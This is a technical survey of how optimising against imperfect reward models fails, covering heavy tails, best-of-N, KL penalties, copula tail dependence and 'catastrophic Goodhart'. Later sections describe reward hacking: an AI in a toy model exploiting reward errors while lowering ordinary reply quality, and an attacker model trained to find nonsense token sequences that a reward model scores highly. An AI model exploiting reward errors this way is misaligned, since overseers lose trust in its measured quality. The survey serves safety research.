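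Yano and colleagues estimate the number of draws at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one as exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]. This formula does not include how common each group is, and for the example above it gives a crossover at about 1.1 draws. They also describe a refinement that includes the 1% base rate and gives about 900 draws, which is closer to the true figure but still too low.

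They also looked for the pattern in real scores, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a maths or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but incorrect answers' scores often had a larger variance. This combination is a warning sign under the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Incorrect answers include a lot of obvious nonsense, and a long tail of very low scores raises the variance without putting any incorrect answers at the top.

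The reversal can also happen in the opposite direction. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, harmful replies always have a reward of 1, while harmless replies have a reward of 0 except for a small fraction η with a large reward R. If ηR is below 1, weak optimisation increases harm and strong optimisation reduces it. With η = 0.001, R = 10 and a base rate of harm of 20%, harm rises to 26% at β = 0.5, returns to its base rate near β = 0.69, and falls to 3% by β = 1. A positive covariance between reward and harm is therefore no more reliable than a negative one for predicting the effect of strong optimisation.

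### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, covering maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers whose correctness was known. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task set, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average accuracy for the same prompts.

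The top eighth was less accurate than average in only six combinations, all on the programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and then fell about 6 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, losing between 8 and 17 points by best-of-32, so the problem would have been visible without a theory of extremes.

An overall measure of ranking quality also did well in this study. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures predict where a cap on N would improve accuracy, on a scale where a perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Accuracy among the top scorers scored 0.983 and rank accuracy, which covers all the answers, scored 0.972, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The reward models that were poor overall were mostly the same ones that failed at the top. This weakens the practical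 case against overall measures, at least for mild selection. The study provides little evidence about strong optimisation, because with 32 answers per prompt, the top eighth is only four answers.

### Copulas and tail dependence

The conditional harm curve describes average harm, which can be low even when a few options are disastrous. Statisticians use copulas to describe how often extreme reward and extreme harm occur together. A copula is the joint distribution of the options' reward quantiles and harm quantiles, each of which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

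Any joint distribution of reward and harm can be split into their separate distributions and a copula, which is unique if both variables are continuous. This is Sklar's theorem, the starting point of *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005). The copula fully describes how reward and harm are paired, but not how large they are. Doubling the gap between the top two rewards leaves it unchanged, whereas, as *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* points out, such a change generally alters the correlation. Best-of-N uses only the ranks of the rewards, so the copula and the distribution of harm are enough to calculate its expected harm exactly.

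The tail dependence coefficient summarises the top corner of the copula. It is the chance that an option is extreme in harm given that it is extreme in reward, in the limit of ever more extreme levels:

λ = limit, as t approaches 1, of P(harm quantile > t | reward quantile > t)

The upper tail dependence coefficient, λ, measures how often the highest-scoring options are also the most harmful. It is based on the fraction of options above quantile t for reward that are also above quantile t for harm. At t = 0.99, for example, this is the fraction of the top 1% by reward that is also in the top 1% by harm. As t approaches 1, the fraction approaches λ, so it falls to zero if λ is 0, but if λ is positive, some of the highest-scoring options remain extremely harmful however high the threshold goes.

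The normal copula, which is the copula of a bivariate normal distribution, has λ = 0 for any correlation below 1. *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) rejects it as a model of systemic financial risk for this reason, since extreme losses appear unconnected far enough into the tail, however high the correlation. With ρ = 0.3, the overlap shrinks like this:

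| Threshold | Share of the top group by reward also in the top group by harm | Share if reward and harm were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 5.6% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The middle column approaches zero, as λ = 0 requires, but in the last row the overlap is still about 40 times what independence would give, and that ratio grows with each row. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* states more formally that some dependence can remain in the tail even when the coefficient is zero. A zero coefficient therefore does not guarantee that the highest-scoring options are safe.

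A λ of zero is even less reassuring if the correlation varies between situations. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) shows that mixing normal copulas with different correlations can leave λ at zero while the overlap stays large very far into the tail. Suppose the correlation between reward and harm is 0.9 on half of an AI system's tasks and −0.3 on the other half, for an average of 0.3. About 22% of the options in the top 0.1% by reward are then also in the top 0.1% by harm, compared with 1.5% if the correlation were 0.3 on every task. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the high-correlation tasks.

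### Zero correlation with joint extremes

The t copula behaves quite differently. To construct it, draw two normal variables and divide both by the same random positive number. When that number happens to be small, both variables become large together. Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, build several further copulas from this representation. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, determines how often the shared divisor comes close to zero, and so how strong the tail dependence is. The formula, which Frahm and colleagues give, is:

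λ = 2 × P(T > √(ν + 1) × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here T follows Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4, λ is about 0.08 when ρ = 0 and about 0.16 when ρ = 0.3.

Two variables can be uncorrelated and still tend to reach extremes together. This cannot happen under a normal copula, where zero correlation means independence, as the textbook chapter *Copulas* notes. The t distribution belongs to the elliptical family, for which Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, call correlation a natural measure of dependence. Even within this family, *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* describes correlation as adequate only for events of moderate size.

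In the t case with ρ = 0, best-of-N leaves expected harm unchanged for every N if harm is symmetric around its average. A small divisor magnifies harm in both directions, so an option with an extreme reward is equally likely to be unusually harmful or unusually harmless, and the conditional harm curve is flat.

The spread of harm does grow as reward rises above the median. With ν = 4, an option with the median reward has a 0.4% chance of being among the most harmful 1% of options. That chance rises to 5% at the 99th percentile of reward and 16% at the 99.9th. Optimisation therefore drifts strongly toward harm if we count only the worst 1% of options as harmful, but not if we measure average harm.

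The right way to count harm depends on whether unusually harmless options make up for unusually harmful ones. Often they do not, because a plan cannot do less than zero damage. If we set every below-average value of harm to zero, expected harm at the 99.9th percentile of reward is about three times its level under the base distribution, even though the correlation between the original variables is exactly zero. Average harm that stays flat as reward rises therefore gives little reassurance about severe or irreversible harms.

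These examples use formulas chosen for convenience. Nobody has shown that the rewards and harms of AI systems follow a t copula, and the choice of copula matters most where there is the least data to settle it.

### Why ordinary behaviour reveals little about the top

Suppose someone tested the earlier example, in which 1% of options are harmful, by checking 1,000 randomly drawn options. The sample would contain about ten harmful options, and their mean reward would probably be below average. The sample would also have an 86% chance of containing no options with a reward above 4, where most options are harmful. Collecting a hundred options with rewards that high would take about 650,000 draws.

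Heavy optimisation can select even rarer options. At β = 2, the harmful options that exponential reweighting selects have an average reward of 7.5. Under the base distribution, only about one option in three million scores that high.

Gui and colleagues show that if two conditional harm curves differ only within the top fraction δ of options, and harm runs from 0 to 1, their expected harms under best-of-N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. This is roughly Nδ when Nδ is small. If the curves differ only in the top 1 in 100,000 options, their expected harms differ by at most 1 percentage point under best-of-1,000. Under best-of-1,000,000, one system could be almost perfectly safe and the other almost always harmful. So no finite test can rule out a reversal at larger N. A sample of 1,000 options can show what best-of-N does for N up to 1,000, but going further requires an assumption about the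 unseen part of the curve.

Fitting a formula to the data does not remove this problem. Frahm and colleagues explain that an estimate based on a specific family of distributions is efficient if the family is right but biased if it is wrong. Methods without such an assumption avoid that bias, but they have larger random errors and require a choice of threshold. A low threshold includes options that are not really extreme, while a high one leaves very few to estimate from. A bell curve fitted to ordinary rewards will give a precise figure for the one-in-a-million option, but that figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from any observation of options that extreme. The theorems on heavy-tailed errors show that the shape of the tail makes a great difference.

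Scoring an option with a reward model usually takes much less effort than having a person judge whether it is harmful. A tester could therefore draw a million options, score them all automatically, and have people check only the top few hundred. The tester would learn far more about strong optimisation this way than by having people check a few hundred options chosen at random. This method would still miss any option too rare to appear in a million draws, as well as any harm the checkers cannot recognise, whatever the option's reward.

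## How heavy tails change what extreme rewards mean

An option can earn an extreme reward because it is extremely good or because the reward greatly overstates its value. The reward can be written as R = V + X, where V is the option's true value and X is the error, the amount by which the reward overstates V. True value counts everything people care about, including any harm. Optimisation favours a high R whether it comes from V or X, and the tails of their distributions largely determine which one it comes from.

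### Why one large term usually accounts for a large sum

Suppose two independent quantities have an unusually large sum. If both follow a standard normal distribution and sum to 6, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as 6 and 0. The likelihood of a value x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so one large deviation is much less likely than two medium ones. If both follow the same exponential distribution, every split is equally likely, because e^(−a) × e^(−b) depends only on the sum a + b.

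With heavy tails, a large sum is more likely to come from one large term and one small term than from two equal ones. Suppose two independent quantities are each at least 1, and each exceeds x with probability 1/x². If they sum to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50, because a value of 99 is only about eight times less likely than 50, while a value of 1 is 125,000 times more likely than 50.

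The same reasoning applies to inferring an option's value from a high reward. Suppose half of all options are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The reward is this value plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the chance that an option is good, given its reward, for three shapes of error. The Laplace distribution has tails that shrink exponentially. The power-law error is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails shrink like 1/x³.

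| Reward | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 80% | 51% |

To reach a reward of 10, a bad option needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. With normal error, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. With Laplace error, it is about four times as likely, and this ratio is the same at every reward from 1 upward. With power-law error, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and the ratio falls towards 1 as the reward rises. An extreme reward is then hardly any evidence of value, so the chance that the option is good falls back towards its base level of 50%. Optimisation does not have to be very strong to reach a reward of 10 with power-law error, since about one option in 4,000 scores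 above that.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded values and errors that are independent of value. As the reward grows, expected value approaches its maximum if the error is normal, a plateau above the base average if it is Laplace, and the base average itself if it is heavy-tailed. They also simulated best-of-N for N up to 512. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, value rose and then fell in every case. A higher starting correlation between reward and value delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, value was still rising at N = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the base average. Heavy-tailed error therefore does not always cause visible damage at the optimisation strengths people test.

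### How a tiny KL divergence can allow an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty may fail to control errors in the reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. They show in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, any target average, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is another distribution whose average exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the original is within the limit.

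The proof constructs a policy that raises the average reward while staying close to the original policy in KL divergence. It takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. Because the rewards above the threshold are all greater than t, they add at least about c to the average, however high t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

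The table applies this construction with c = 10 to rewards that exceed x with probability 1/x², for which the average starts at 2.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after | Average reward after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 0.0013 |

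If the rewards instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising the average by 20 would take a KL divergence of at least 17. Theorem 2 shows that, for light-tailed rewards in general, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and a tiny divergence permits only a tiny change in it. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, which build a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receive a reward for the finished text.

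In the last row of the table, the model behaves 99.99% of the time as it did before training. If true value is light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to it, so average value barely changes while average reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, since the model ends up about as good as it was before training.

That reassurance depends on value being light-tailed in both directions. If hidden harm is itself heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to harm just as it does to reward, and a policy with a very small KL divergence from the base distribution can still have very large expected harm.

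The formula for exponential reweighting also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. It divides by the average of exp(βR), which is then infinite for every β above zero, so the training problem has no best solution. A real model has finitely many possible replies, so a best solution exists, but it may put nearly all its probability on a few replies with extreme rewards.

It is less clear where training would end up. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits earn enormous rewards, lowering the quality of ordinary replies reduces the reward only a little, while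 exploiting less often reduces it a lot. An AI that had to limit its KL divergence would therefore lower quality first.

### When the error cancels out

Independent error with sufficiently light tails does much less damage. The factor exp(βR) in exponential reweighting equals exp(βV) × exp(βX). If value and error are independent, the average splits in the same way and the error factor cancels:

expected value after reweighting = E[V exp(βV)] / E[exp(βV)]

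This is exactly what an error-free reward would achieve at the same β. It follows that if value has no upper limit, its expected level grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero (Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues).

The theorem assumes only light tails, but it requires tails lighter than exponential. Suppose value is standard normal and the error X exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The average of exp(βX) is then infinite once β reaches 1, so expected value, which equals β here, cannot exceed 1.

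Even a harmless error makes optimisation less efficient. If value is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is normal with standard deviation 2, any given gain in value takes five times the KL divergence that it would without the error. Most of the movement away from the base distribution goes into finding options whose errors happen to raise their reward.

### Selecting everything above a threshold

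The contrast between heavy and light tails also appears without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that picks at random, by base probability, from the options whose reward exceeds a threshold t, and examine how expected value changes as t rises. Their Theorem 5 covers independent errors that are subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. If value has a finite average and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's, expected value returns to its base level as t rises.

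To pass a threshold of 1,000, an option with a value of 0 needs an error above 1,000, while an option with a value of 10 needs an error above 990. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², the better option is only 2% more likely to pass. If errors are exponential with an average size of 1, it is about 22,000 times as likely to pass.

The proof divides options into four ranges of value and shows that none of them can move the average much. Options with very low values are rare and need even larger errors to pass. Options with ordinary values pass at almost equal rates, so their proportions barely change. Options with fairly large values still need fairly large errors to pass, and that combination is unlikely for the reason given above. Options whose value alone nearly reaches the threshold are much rarer than errors of that size.

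Theorem 6 gives the opposite result for very light tails. Expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises if value has no upper limit and each extra unit of error becomes ever less likely relative to the last, as with a normal distribution. Exponential errors do not qualify because each extra unit is always equally unlikely relative to the last.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

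El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same sum, but they ask whether reward and value remain correlated among the options above a threshold. In the weak case described earlier, with value between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation disappears once the threshold is high enough. The average value of these options levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at only 0.58 if the average error is 1, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

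When value and error are both normal, the correlation weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the value's, the correlation starts to weaken substantially only once selection is stricter than roughly one option in 10²¹.

When the error in the reward follows a power law, even mild optimisation can be counterproductive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this may happen when the fraction of options selected is below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between reward and value. At a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, that threshold is 48%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from an idealised model with a bounded value, so they are better treated as a warning than as a rule.

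The correlation even becomes negative here, so this is the strong form. Suppose the threshold is 100 and errors exceed x with a probability proportional to 1/x³. An option with a value of 0 needs an error above 100 to pass, and when it passes, it exceeds the threshold by 50 on average. An option with a value of 1 needs an error above 99, and exceeds the threshold by only 49.5 on average. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have slightly higher rewards. As the threshold rises, the average value of the options that pass falls from its earlier peak towards its base level.

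The tail of the value matters as well as the tail of the error. When both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates the extremes. If value has the heavier tail, the correlation between reward and value among the top scorers approaches 1, and the reward becomes an excellent guide. Yano and colleagues similarly find that best-of-N can improve steadily with heavy-tailed rewards as long as correct answers have the dominant tail. If error has the heavier tail, decline is certain but can come very late. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it begins only when selection reaches about the top one in 4 million.

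They could not solve the case of log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed but lighter than a power law. Their numerical results suggest that value rises, falls and then rises to a new high, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. Even if the calculation is right, value must eventually return to its base level, because log-normal errors satisfy the conditions of Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues.

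### Why independent error cannot do worse than chance

In all these examples with independent error, the worst outcome is that expected value returns to the base level. An option with value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v. If errors have the same distribution for every option, a higher value can never reduce the chance of passing. The options that pass are therefore at least as good, on average, as a random pick, however heavy the error's tail. The same holds for best-of-N and exponential reweighting, since both favour higher rewards.

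Optimisation can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on value, with bad options tending to have larger or more variable errors. The errors need not be heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues simulated normal errors whose spread was greatest for the worst options. In four of six such settings, value under best-of-N peaked and then declined as N grew, and in the worst case it ended below a random pick's. In one of the failing settings, the reward still ranked the better of two options higher 83% of the time.

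Net value can return to its base level while harm rises far above its own. Suppose the reward counts every benefit correctly but omits harm, so that the error is the hidden harm itself. If that harm is heavy-tailed and independent of net value, the highest-scoring options combine enormous benefits with almost equally enormous harms, which leaves net value at its base level. This matters a great deal if the benefits and harms fall on different people. If the error is instead a scoring glitch unrelated to benefits or harms, the rate of harm among options with extreme rewards stays at its base level. Optimisation therefore drifts toward harm only if error and harm are linked and the link persists at the extremes, which is the tail dependence described earlier.

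### When the worst options have the largest errors

The strength and direction of the link between value and error can matter more than the weight of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which value is never negative and averages 1, and options with lower value tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the options that pass falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, partly because a given threshold is then more selective. The difference disappears if we measure selection by the fraction of options that pass. Under very strict selection, the top fraction α has an average value of about α, whatever the weight of the tail.

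Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang describes an even worse case, in which optimisation drives value down without limit. Values are zero or negative, with an average of −1, and an option with value −v is e^v times rarer than one with value 0. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of value. Only its tail changes, becoming heavier as value falls. The likelihood of an error of size x shrinks like x^(−5) for options with value 0 and like x^(−4.1) for those with value −9, approaching x^(−4) as value falls further.

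Options with value −9 are about 8,100 times rarer than options with value 0. But their errors have a heavier tail, so they are roughly 250,000 times more likely to have an error a million times the typical size. At that level of reward, they therefore outnumber the options with value 0. Still higher rewards tend to come from even worse options, and expected value falls without limit as reward rises.

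Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. The reward is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options, and if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the value's, reward and value have a correlation of 0.995. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction is artificial and meant only to show what is possible, but it proves that high correlation, zero bias and constant variance together do not guarantee that strong optimisation is safe.

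### A recommender tuned on the wrong assumption

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which the error comes from a plausible mistake about people. A system recommends items, each represented by a number, and after each one the user asks for something higher or lower. The user wants a blend of a fixed taste and the average of everything recommended so far. The designer chooses how far the system moves after each reply, and recommendations score higher when they match what the user wants at the time.

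The designer tests each setting on a simulated user whose fixed taste counts for as much as 50 past recommendations. A real user's fixed taste counts for only as much as 5, so the test underestimates how much the system changes what people want. Over 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the test score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The best attainable true value was 56,539.

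Optimising the test score thus lost more than 98% of what was attainable, despite a correlation that many designers would welcome. This loss is measured against the best setting rather than a random one, so it does not show that optimisation did worse than chance. The scoring formula also makes extreme scores likely, because a perfect match earns 100,000 points in a single round while a miss of 0.1 earns about 100. A few near-perfect matches can therefore determine the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the errors appear heavy-tailed, but they do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

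### Is the error independent in practice?

Both 2024 papers express doubt about independence. Kwa and colleagues, whose Theorems 4, 5 and 6 require it, write that it seems to be violated in practice. They also found that the obvious ways to relax the assumption make the theorems false. In their counterexample, value is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value and has a light tail, yet expected value no longer grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because options with value near 1 need the least error to pass a high threshold. The counterexample still works because the limit is finite.

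El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that goal and error are probably not independent for algorithms deployed in the world, so their theorems for independent errors do not apply there. Dependence can arise, they say, when a test score varies within a fairly narrow range while real outcomes range from excellent to disastrous. The error is the score minus the outcome's value, so a huge positive error then means the outcome is a disaster. How much damage optimisation does might depend less on the test than on whether terrible outcomes have a heavier tail than wonderful ones. They call this argument somewhat speculative.

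Dependence between error and true value would also resolve a conflict between theory and experiment. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in the models they tested, and their Theorem 4 implies that independent light-tailed error should not reduce true value. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimising against small reward models eventually reduced it. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because high-error replies have features that are bad in themselves. They acknowledge other possibilities, such as heavy tails that their search missed or that exist only in the reward models used in the earlier experiments.

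### What measurements of reward models have found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. The smaller model's rewards for random strings looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were also approximately normal.

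Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best ones scored only modestly higher than normal text and were astronomically unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35, roughly that of best-of-N with N above a million. If the rewards were heavy-tailed, a policy could gain far more reward for the same KL divergence.

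These measurements could have missed a moderately heavy tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates depended on the choice of threshold. It also gives the standard error of a common estimate of tail shape as (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of extreme scores and ξ is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 scores, which gives a standard error of about 0.08, too large to distinguish an exponential tail from one that shrinks like 1/x⁷.

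Newer results mostly agree for ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics. In nine further examples, chosen to check the pattern from two earlier ones, the full score distributions were lopsided or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well. That fit may not extend to the one-in-a-million score, which is much further into the tail.

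*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does not conflict with this, because it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It estimated reward tails for 500 prompts, using 1,024 replies to each, and found a range from light to heavy. But it first rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many replies score close to the maximum. A reward with a maximum cannot have a heavy tail in the sense used here.

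Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. They then trained a small language model with a KL penalty and scored it with a stronger reward model not used in training. With the altered rewards, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

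Raising rewards to a power does not change their order, so best-of-N would have picked the same replies either way. The experiment therefore isolates one danger of heavy tails, that a few huge rewards can dominate training, and does not test whether the highest-ranked replies are good.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model whose top scores had looked normal on mathematics. They passed the attacker's raw tokens straight to the reward model, without the prompt, which let the attacker find nonsensical token sequences that scored very highly. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A tail heavier than normal may still be light by the strict definition, and ordinary chatbots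 do not pass their output to reward models in this way. But the result shows that a reward model's behaviour on ordinary text is a poor guide to the rewards a strong optimiser can find.

All these studies measured the tail of the reward, but the theorems mostly concern the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward strong evidence of a light-tailed error, since otherwise heavy tails in value and error would have to cancel out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worry about exactly that case, in which a disaster barely lowers the reward and the error is as large as the damage.

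Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct look at the error, because incorrect answers all have the same value and any variation in their scores is error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of incorrect answers that score above each level. The curve falls ever more steeply if the error is normal, approaches a straight line if its tail is exponential, and flattens out if its tail is heavy. The plot is less useful for harms that vary in severity, because the scores of harmful options reflect differences in value as well as error.

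## How the share of harmful options and the size of the search matter

The risk depends not only on the shape of the tails but also on how many options are harmful and how many the optimiser compares. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) model all three together in *An unethical optimization principle*. They consider a company whose AI searches for profitable strategies, such as rules for pricing insurance. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for an otherwise identical John Smith. A discriminatory pricing rule can look profitable until customers, courts or regulators punish the company for it. Their principle is that an AI maximising returns is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, unless its objective allows sufficiently for that risk.

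### The unethical odds ratio

In the model, an AI draws S strategies at random and picks the one with the highest apparent return. This is best-of-N with N = S. A fraction η of the strategies is harmful, which for Beale and colleagues means that stakeholders might later penalise the company for using them. Harmful strategies have the same distribution of returns as harmless ones, except that it is stretched by a factor of 1 + γ and then shifted up by Δ. With normally distributed returns, Δ is the difference between the two averages, and γ is the proportional increase in the standard deviation.

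Let p be the probability that the chosen strategy is harmful. The unethical odds ratio, written Υ (upsilon), compares the odds of harm after the search with the odds for a random pick:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If Υ is 1, the search is no more likely to choose a harmful option than picking at random. If Υ is 10, the chance of a harmful choice is 9% when 1% of the options are harmful, and 35% when 5% are.

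When Δ and γ are both zero, each of the S strategies is equally likely to have the highest apparent return. Each is harmful with probability η, so the chance that the AI chooses a harmful one is also η, however many strategies it compares. A larger search makes harm more likely only if harmful strategies have some advantage in apparent return. Beale and colleagues expect such an advantage because the apparent return leaves out the penalty.

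### Normal, exponential and power-law returns

Beale and colleagues find the effect of a very large search using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. A shorter route gives the same limits. As S grows, the winning return rises, so Υ approaches the ratio between the two groups' chances of exceeding a very high return x. If a harmless option exceeds x with probability T(x), a harmful one does so with probability T((x − Δ)/(1 + γ)), and the ratio is:

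T((x − Δ)/(1 + γ)) / T(x)

With normal returns, this ratio grows without limit if either advantage is positive and the other is not negative, so a harmful choice becomes almost certain as S grows, however small η is. For example, if harmful options have a mean advantage of half a standard deviation and no other advantage, they are 4.6 times as likely as harmless ones to exceed 3 standard deviations and 19 times as likely to exceed 6.

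With exponential returns that average 1, T(x) is e^(−x), and the ratio becomes exp[(γx + Δ)/(1 + γ)]. If γ is positive, this also grows without limit. If γ is zero, x drops out and the odds ratio settles at e^Δ, which is about 1.65 for Δ = 0.5. The claim in the paper's abstract that p tends to 1 unless returns are fat-tailed is therefore slightly too broad.

The third case is the Pareto distribution, a power law in which returns exceed x with probability x^(−ν) for x above 1. A smaller tail index ν means a heavier tail. The ratio is now:

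(1 + γ)^ν × [x / (x − Δ)]^ν

The second factor approaches 1 as x grows, because a fixed head start matters less for larger returns, so the odds ratio approaches (1 + γ)^ν. With ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, this is 1.5⁷, or about 17. If 1% of options are harmful, the odds of harm rise from 1/99 to about 17/99, a probability of 15%. With γ = 0.05, the odds ratio is only 1.4.

The next table keeps η at 1% and γ at 0.5 and varies the tail index.

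| Tail index ν | Limiting odds ratio | Limiting chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| 7 | 17 | 15% |
| 12 | 130 | 57% |
| 20 | 3,300 | 97% |

Knowing only that returns are fat-tailed is therefore not very reassuring, because at ν = 20 the limit is hardly better than the near certainty that normal returns give.

### Why heavy tails limit the harm here

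When γ = 0.5, a harmless option has to be 1.5 times as far out in its own distribution to match the reward of a harmful one. Under a power law with ν = 2, options that far out are only 2.25 times rarer, so harmless options remain common among those with the highest reward. Under a normal distribution, going 1.5 times as far out, from 4 to 6 standard deviations, makes options about 32,000 times rarer.

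This is compatible with the earlier results in which heavy-tailed error was the danger, because in both cases a heavy tail makes an extreme reward less informative. It weakened the evidence that an option was good in the earlier results, whereas in the model of Beale and colleagues it weakens the evidence that an option is harmful. Heavy tails move the outcome closer to that of a random pick, which is bad if optimisation was helping and good if it was hurting.

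The protection also depends on using best-of-N, because a few enormous returns can dominate exponential reweighting. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the average reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws. When it holds, best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart that a KL penalty can allow.

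Even under best-of-N, a heavy tail alone does not limit the harm. Replacing every return by its logarithm leaves the ranking, and so the choice, unchanged. The Pareto returns with ν = 7 become exponential, and the stretch by 1.5 becomes a shift of 2.84 standard deviations. This gives the same odds ratio of e^2.84, or 17. Log-normal returns, which are also heavy-tailed, become normal, and the stretch again becomes a shift, so the odds ratio grows without limit as N grows. Beale and colleagues also list the log-normal among the distributions for which any positive γ is enough. The harm is limited in the Pareto case because both conditions hold: the returns follow a power law, and the advantage only multiplies them by a constant.

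The Pareto limit of 15% also requires the two groups to have exactly the same tail index. If harmless returns have ν = 7 and harmful ones have ν = 6, the ratio grows in proportion to x and harm becomes almost certain. If the indexes are swapped, the chance of a harmful choice falls to zero. Yano and colleagues give a general theorem for choosing between correct and incorrect answers, in which the limit is certain success, certain failure or a critical case in between. The 15% limit is an example of the critical case, which they expect to be very rare in practice. For normal rewards, the critical case requires the two distributions to be identical.

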